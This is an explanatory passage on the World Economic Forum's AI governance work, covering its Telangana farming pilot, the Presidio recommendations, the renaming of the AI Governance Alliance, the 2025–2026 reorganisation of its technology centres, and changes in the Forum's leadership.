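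NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, nonetheless called the results "promising and replicable", according to the Deccan Chronicle's *NITI Aayog Lauds Telangana's AI Booster for Agriculture*, which put the price gain at 11% instead of 8%. In October 2023 the state expanded the project, raising its target from 100,000 farmers by 2025 to 500,000 farmers growing five crops. Colombia's centre adapted the model for 700 growers of avocado, cacao and coffee, and the World Economic Forum reports 30% higher yields there, again without mentioning a control group. The network was copying a pilot, as intended, before anyone had shown how well it worked.

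As part of the project, the Forum drafted a framework of rules for managing farm data and helped Telangana set up an exchange where companies, scientists and officials could share it. Even if yields did rise, that would not show whether those rules protect the farmers whose data is shared.

### From buyers to developers

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people were soon using generative AI without going through a procurement officer. The Forum responded by holding a summit with a group called AI Commons at the Centre's San Francisco offices on 26–28 April 2023. In the World Economic Forum's *Breaking Down Barriers* (2023), Schwab called for action before "the window of opportunity for guiding the technology closes".

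More than 100 people took part, and on 14 June the Forum published 30 recommendations, named after the former army base where the participants had met. The World Economic Forum's *Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI* (2023) are for developers, governments and users. The Irish Computer Society's *WEF Publishes Recommendations on Generative AI* (2023) highlights disclosing where AI is used, transparency, and ways of tracing the origin of content. The recommendations also call for more international cooperation on regulation and better public understanding of AI.

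The Forum set up the AI Governance Alliance the same month to continue the work, with members from business, government, universities and civil society. The Alliance had three working groups, which covered safe systems, responsible use in industry, and regulation. In January 2024 it published a briefing paper for each group.

The safety paper was the World Economic Forum's *Presidio AI Framework* (2024), written with IBM Consulting. It deals with a problem that buyers' guides had mostly avoided. When one company trains a general model, another adapts it for medical use and a hospital builds it into a service, each can assume that another has checked for a given risk. Digital Watch's *The AI Governance Alliance of the World Economic Forum unveiled the Presidio* summarises the remedy as measures to reduce risk throughout a model's life, from creation through adaptation to retirement. The framework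 divides responsibility among a model's creators, adapters and users. It also favours early checks, because a fault in the original model can pass into every product built on it.

This was a better account of how generative AI reaches the public than anything in the procurement guidelines, but it was harder to enforce. An official can write the procurement guidelines into a contract and withhold payment if the supplier ignores them. The Presidio documents are voluntary, and neither sets up an audit or a penalty, so a developer could help write the framework and then release a model without following it. Taking part in the Alliance does not commit a company to its conclusions either, because under the Forum's standard disclaimer such papers do not necessarily represent the views of all its members and partners.

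Voluntary documents can still matter if a regulator adopts them, as the British government did with the procurement guidelines. In its later work on regulation, the Alliance advised governments to look for gaps in existing law before writing new laws. Its papers on AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision, recommended stricter oversight for agents with more freedom to act.

### From governance to adoption

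By November 2026 the AI Governance Alliance had become the AI Global Alliance. Cathy Li oversees it as head of the Forum's Centre for AI Excellence. Her profile on the Forum's website, *Cathy Li*, gives neither a date nor a reason for the change. Its description of the Alliance still includes the word "responsible" but emphasises deployment. According to the profile, the Alliance exists to "prepare countries and societies for the intelligent era" through frameworks, incentives and practices for the responsible development and deployment of AI "at scale".

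The Forum's wider technology programme has a similar emphasis. The World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) describes the challenge as accelerating innovation while sharing the benefits widely and managing the risks. The technology chapter has sections on converging technologies, cyber resilience and emerging technologies, but none on AI governance, and there is no mention of the Alliance. One report it highlights is about how companies can gain a competitive advantage by combining technologies. The new AI centres in London, Paris and Abu Dhabi share this emphasis.

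Adoption had been an aim of the Forum's AI work from the start, so its later work on adoption is weak evidence that it lost interest in risk once its members had products to sell. The 2020 procurement project was called "Unlocking Public Sector AI", and Kay Firth-Butterfield, then the Forum's head of AI, said at its launch that more had to be done "to speed up the adoption of trusted AI". According to the World Economic Forum, the Malaysian centre worked with Microsoft in 2023 on a report estimating that generative AI could unlock $113.4 billion of productive capacity in the country. The World Economic Forum's *Unlocking Value from Generative AI* (2024), the second of the Alliance's three briefing papers, was about adoption by business and came out while "governance" was still in the Alliance's name.

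The more generous reading, which has some merit, is that safe use requires wide use. The British guidelines say that the consequences of an AI system often become clear only once it is running, so an organisation that never uses AI won't learn to manage it. Poorer countries have a further reason to want experience with AI. The World Economic Forum's paper on the Brazilian trials noted that these countries often import systems trained on foreign data, and that their public bodies frequently lack the data and skills to adjust them. Rwanda's centre helped the government write a national AI policy that combines promoting the technology with overseeing it. The centre's tasks under that policy include measuring the country's readiness for AI each year and drafting protocols for sharing data.

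But people learn from wide use only if someone records what goes wrong. The Telangana project's list of measures covered yield, profit, water, pesticide, the number of farmers reached and whether farmers followed the chatbot's advice. It did not include how often that advice was wrong, so a farmer who ignored a bad recommendation would have counted as an adoption problem.

The new name therefore seems to be a more accurate description of what the Forum had been doing since 2020 rather than a change of direction. The attempt to set expectations for developers of AI models was the newer and weaker part of the programme, and it had no means of enforcement. If the Alliance believes that wide use makes AI safer, it could ask its members to publish their failures as well as their successes, but its stated aims include nothing of this kind.

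## How the Forum divided and renamed its technology programmes, 2025–2026

The Forum dropped the word "governance" from the name of its AI Governance Alliance during a wider reorganisation of its technology work. Until 2025 the name "Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution" could mean the Forum's own technology unit, the AI programme inside that unit, a member of the network of local centres, or the San Francisco office where the programme began. By 2026 the four were separate, and only the network kept the old name.

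| What the old name covered | Name in 2026 | Earliest dated evidence found |
|---|---|---|
| The Forum's own technology unit | Centre for Frontier Technologies and Innovation | 7 January 2026 |
| The AI programme | Centre for AI Excellence | 9 September 2025 |
| The local centres | Fourth Industrial Revolution Network | Name unchanged |
| The office in the Presidio | World Economic Forum San Francisco | Called a "strategic West Coast hub" in September 2026 |

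Two of the network's newest affiliates, the European Centre for AI Excellence in Paris and the Centre for Frontier Technologies in Abu Dhabi, have names very similar to those of the Forum's own units. Both opened in January 2026. The Abu Dhabi centre works on quantum technologies, robotics and space, which are three of the four subjects remaining at the Forum's Centre.

### Dating the changes

The Forum seems to have made these changes without announcing them, so the dates have to come from archived copies of its web pages. Its page *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, archived in June 2025, still has the old name and lists AI first among the Centre's subjects. The Forum's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025), which describes the position on 30 June 2025, also treats the AI Governance Alliance as part of the Centre.

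By 9 September 2025 the World Economic Forum listed Cathy Li as head of the Centre for AI Excellence. Her alliance still had its original name in that profile, but it had become the AI Global Alliance by 1 November, according to the author biography beside the Forum's *How can we take AI to the edge of possibility?*. The Centre's own new name was in use by 7 January 2026, when it appeared in a list of centres on a page stored as the Forum's *Forum Stories*.

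These are the latest possible dates for each change, and the Forum may have made the decisions well before them. An archived page with a new name proves that the name existed when the copy was stored, but an old name on a page is only weak evidence that the name was still current, because the Forum does not update everything at once. An older Forum biography describing Li as deputy head of the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution was still online in April 2026, at least seven months after she had taken up her new post.

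The Forum's website also makes it easy to date the change too early, because it attaches the current list of centres to old articles. An article published in 2024, for example, appears with the list from January 2026. A reader who relied on the article's date would conclude that the Centre changed its name at least a year before it probably did. The Forum has also filed a video with the old title, the World Economic Forum's *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, under the new name.

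### A smaller Centre

The Centre now concentrates on robotics and autonomous mobility, biotechnology, space and quantum technologies. In June 2025 it had 14 initiatives, more than 400 business partners and more than 500 "innovators and Technology Pioneers". Technology Pioneers are start-ups that the Forum selects each year. The Forum's *Centre for Frontier Technologies and Innovation* page, saved in July 2026, lists four initiatives, more than 125 partners and more than 400 innovators and pioneers.

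On those figures the Centre lost about 70% of its initiatives and partners in a year, but the two sets of numbers are probably not comparable. The loss of AI explains part of the fall, because a company that had worked with the Centre only on AI would drop out of its total without leaving the Forum. The Forum also changed what it was counting, from 14 "global initiatives" to four "key technology initiatives". The July 2026 page links to "all our initiatives", which suggests that there are more than four.

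The Technology Convergence Initiative is probably one of them. The Centre launched it in 2024–2025 to study how new technologies work together, and the World Economic Forum was still running it in 2026, but it is not among the four. Other programmes may have finished. The EDISON Alliance, which the Centre ran to widen access to digital health care, education and finance, had passed its 2025 target and reached more than a billion people. A fair comparison would count the initiatives of both successor centres against the original 14.

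The number of innovators and pioneers fell by only about a fifth, which is consistent with the start-up communities having stayed with the Centre. The Centre's head was still responsible for them in March 2026.

Robotics and autonomous vehicles were in separate technology platforms in about 2019 but now share an initiative. Data policy and digital trade, the two fields of law among the old platforms, are not among the four initiatives. In June 2025 the Centre's front page still gave Schwab's reason for founding it, warning that the rapid pace of technology was "overwhelming institutions" and exposing businesses and society to unmanaged risks. By July 2026 the warning was gone from the page, where the Centre instead promised to help technologies "scale faster – from the lab to real-world impact", safely and equitably.

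This is weak evidence of what the staff do, and the quantum initiative still lists responsible governance among its aims. Both versions of the page also have the same motto about unlocking "the potential of frontier technologies", so the new name was not a complete break. But a government seeking help with a draft regulation would find less on the new page to suggest that the Centre offers it.

### The network and the San Francisco office

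The World Economic Forum now lists the network separately from its 11 centres and six offices in *Our institutional framework*, part of its annual report for 2025–2026. The Centre's page still presents the network as belonging to the Centre, so the division is less clear in practice.

The Forum has not explained why the network kept the old name. One practical reason may be that 14 of the 24 centres in the June 2026 impact report have "Fourth Industrial Revolution" in their titles, and the Forum would need the agreement of governments and other hosts to change them. None of the five centres launched in January 2026 uses the phrase. If later centres also leave it out, it will become rarer even if no existing centre is renamed.

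The San Francisco office opened in 2017 as the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution and is now a regional office for the whole Forum. The Forum describes it as a bridge between the Americas, Asia and its global networks. In 2025–2026 the office held discussions with the governments of Ireland, Brazil, Norway and Kazakhstan. It also brought people from nearly 40 countries to the Presidio for large meetings, including one on cities and one on manufacturing and supply chains.

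The Forum's centres for AI Excellence, Financial and Monetary Systems, and Urban Transformation are credited with running programmes there. The Centre for Frontier Technologies and Innovation is not mentioned, although it had held its annual technology retreat in the city a year earlier, under its old name. It may still have staff there, but the office no longer depends on it. The Forum's main base in the United States is New York.

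The Forum separated some of its offices from the network, but its 15-person liaison office in India still contributes directly to it, with work on farming, AI regulation and space.

### Who has led the Centre

It is not clear when Murat Sönmez, the Centre's first head, left the post. Jeremy Jurgens had succeeded him by July 2025, according to the World Economic Forum's *Jeremy Jurgens*. Jurgens had worked at the Forum since 1999 and had run the Davos meeting. He had also been chief business officer, the title Sönmez held when the Forum announced the Centre.

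Jurgens had shared the leadership for at least part of the time since Sönmez's tenure. The World Economic Forum's *Sebastian Buckup* describes Buckup as a former co-head who oversaw the affiliate centres, the start-up communities and the "deep tech" teams. By the end of June 2025 he was running the Forum's Centre for Nature and Climate. Li, the deputy head, had joined the Forum in 2018 from GroupM, the media-buying arm of the advertising group WPP, and led its work on AI, data and the metaverse before taking over the AI centre.

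The division also removed AI from Jurgens's responsibilities. In September 2025, the World Economic Forum's *Stephan Mergenthaler* listed Mergenthaler, the Forum's chief technology officer, as overseeing its AI initiatives. A later version of the Forum's *Jeremy Jurgens*, stored in March 2026, lists Jurgens as responsible for frontier technologies, cybersecurity, the start-up communities and the network, but does not mention AI.

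Jurgens may since have handed over the network. He was overseeing it three months before its June 2026 impact report, but the report's foreword is by Maroun Kairouz, another managing director, and Manju George, the network's head of strategy and impact. This is weak evidence, and the Forum does not appear to have announced any change in Jurgens's role.

### Changes at the top of the Forum

The Forum's leadership was unsettled throughout this period. Schwab resigned abruptly in April 2025. Prokerala's *World Economic Forum board names Christine Lagarde as new chief* links his exit to whistleblower allegations. Schwab denied wrongdoing, and in August the Forum announced that an investigation had found no material misconduct by him. Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, and André Hoffmann, vice-chairman of the drug maker Roche, became interim co-chairs of the board.

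Børge Brende, the president and chief executive, resigned on 26 February 2026. According to Arab News' *CEO of World Economic Forum quits after Epstein ties scrutinized* (2026), the Forum had opened an independent review a few weeks earlier into his contacts with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. US Justice Department documents showed that the two men had met for three business dinners and exchanged emails and text messages. Brende said he had not known of Epstein's crimes when they first met in 2018, and the review found no concerns beyond those already disclosed. Alois Zwinggi became interim president and chief executive.

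In late June Fink and Hoffmann proposed shrinking the 28-member board of trustees and concentrating power in fewer hands, but the trustees refused, according to *Wie gehts weiter an der WEF-Spitze?* (2026) in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz. In late August Bilanz's *WEF* (2026) described a revolt against the leadership, in which most of the trustees backed Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB). Thomas Buberl, chief executive of the insurer Axa, left the board at about the same time, according to Swissinfo's *Axa CEO Thomas Buberl leaves WEF board* (2026).

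The Forum's rules limit trustees to nine years, but Bilanz's *Amtsdauer einiger Stiftungsräte des WEF widerspricht Regeln* (2026) found that Lagarde and five others had served for ten years or more. The National's *Christine Lagarde set to become WEF chairwoman this week* (2026) reported that the board changed a rule before it voted on her appointment as chairwoman. That rule may have been the nine-year limit.

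On 4 December 2026 the trustees voted unanimously to offer Lagarde the role of chair. According to Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026), she is due to leave the ECB on 7 February 2027 and start at the Forum in the second half of March, and Fink and Hoffmann will stay on until then. The appointment still needs clearance from the ECB's ethics committee. ABC News' *World Economic Forum offers Lagarde its top job* (2026) described the role as leading the Forum, but it is not the post Brende left. As of 5 December there was no sign of a permanent president and chief executive to replace Zwinggi.

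Most of these events happened too late to have caused the division of the Centre. Li was running the AI centre more than five months before Brende resigned, and the Centre was also renamed before his resignation. Only Schwab's departure came early enough to have played a part, and none of these accounts connects it with the reorganisation.

### The new strategy and the "Intelligent Age"

Fink and Hoffmann gave the best clue to the Forum's reasons in the *Annual Report 2024-2025*, where they wrote that it had to "cut through the complexity that too often hinders progress" and promised to streamline its operations and focus on "impact rather than words". They named growth, resilience and innovation as the Forum's three imperatives. A year later these were its official areas of focus, and it described its strategy as "more focused and streamlined".

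This seems to mean fewer, larger programmes grouped under five themes: people, growth, geopolitics and trade, technology, and the planet. The Forum also says that a better "operating model" will let it work faster and offer more to its stakeholders. The Centre's shorter list of initiatives fits that description, but splitting one centre into two fits only if the aim was to give each a clearer subject, which the Forum has not said.

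The Forum had also begun to call the period the "Intelligent Age", a newer phrase of Schwab's that focuses mainly on AI, whereas his "fourth industrial revolution" had covered many technologies more or less equally. The theme of Davos in January 2025 was "Collaboration for the Intelligent Age", and that month the Forum used the phrase when it announced a new Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in Oman. Brende later used both terms in one sentence of the *Annual Report 2024-2025*. By then, "Preparing nations for the Intelligent Age" was one of the Centre's four areas of work.

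The phrase "Intelligent Age" may have influenced the division, since an organisation that believed AI defined the age would have good reason to give it a separate centre, but this is only an inference from the timing. The phrase also fits poorly with Schwab's earlier claim. Each of his first three industrial revolutions lasted for decades, but the Forum announced another age within ten years of announcing the fourth. Schwab could answer that the Intelligent Age is a stage of the same revolution, but then it is unclear why it needed a new name.

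The phrase "Intelligent Age" may not last as long as "Fourth Industrial Revolution". The Forum's annual report for 2025–2026 is the first to cover a full year without Schwab. Its chapter on the Forum's work does not use "Intelligent Age", but it does describe the Fourth Industrial Revolution Network.
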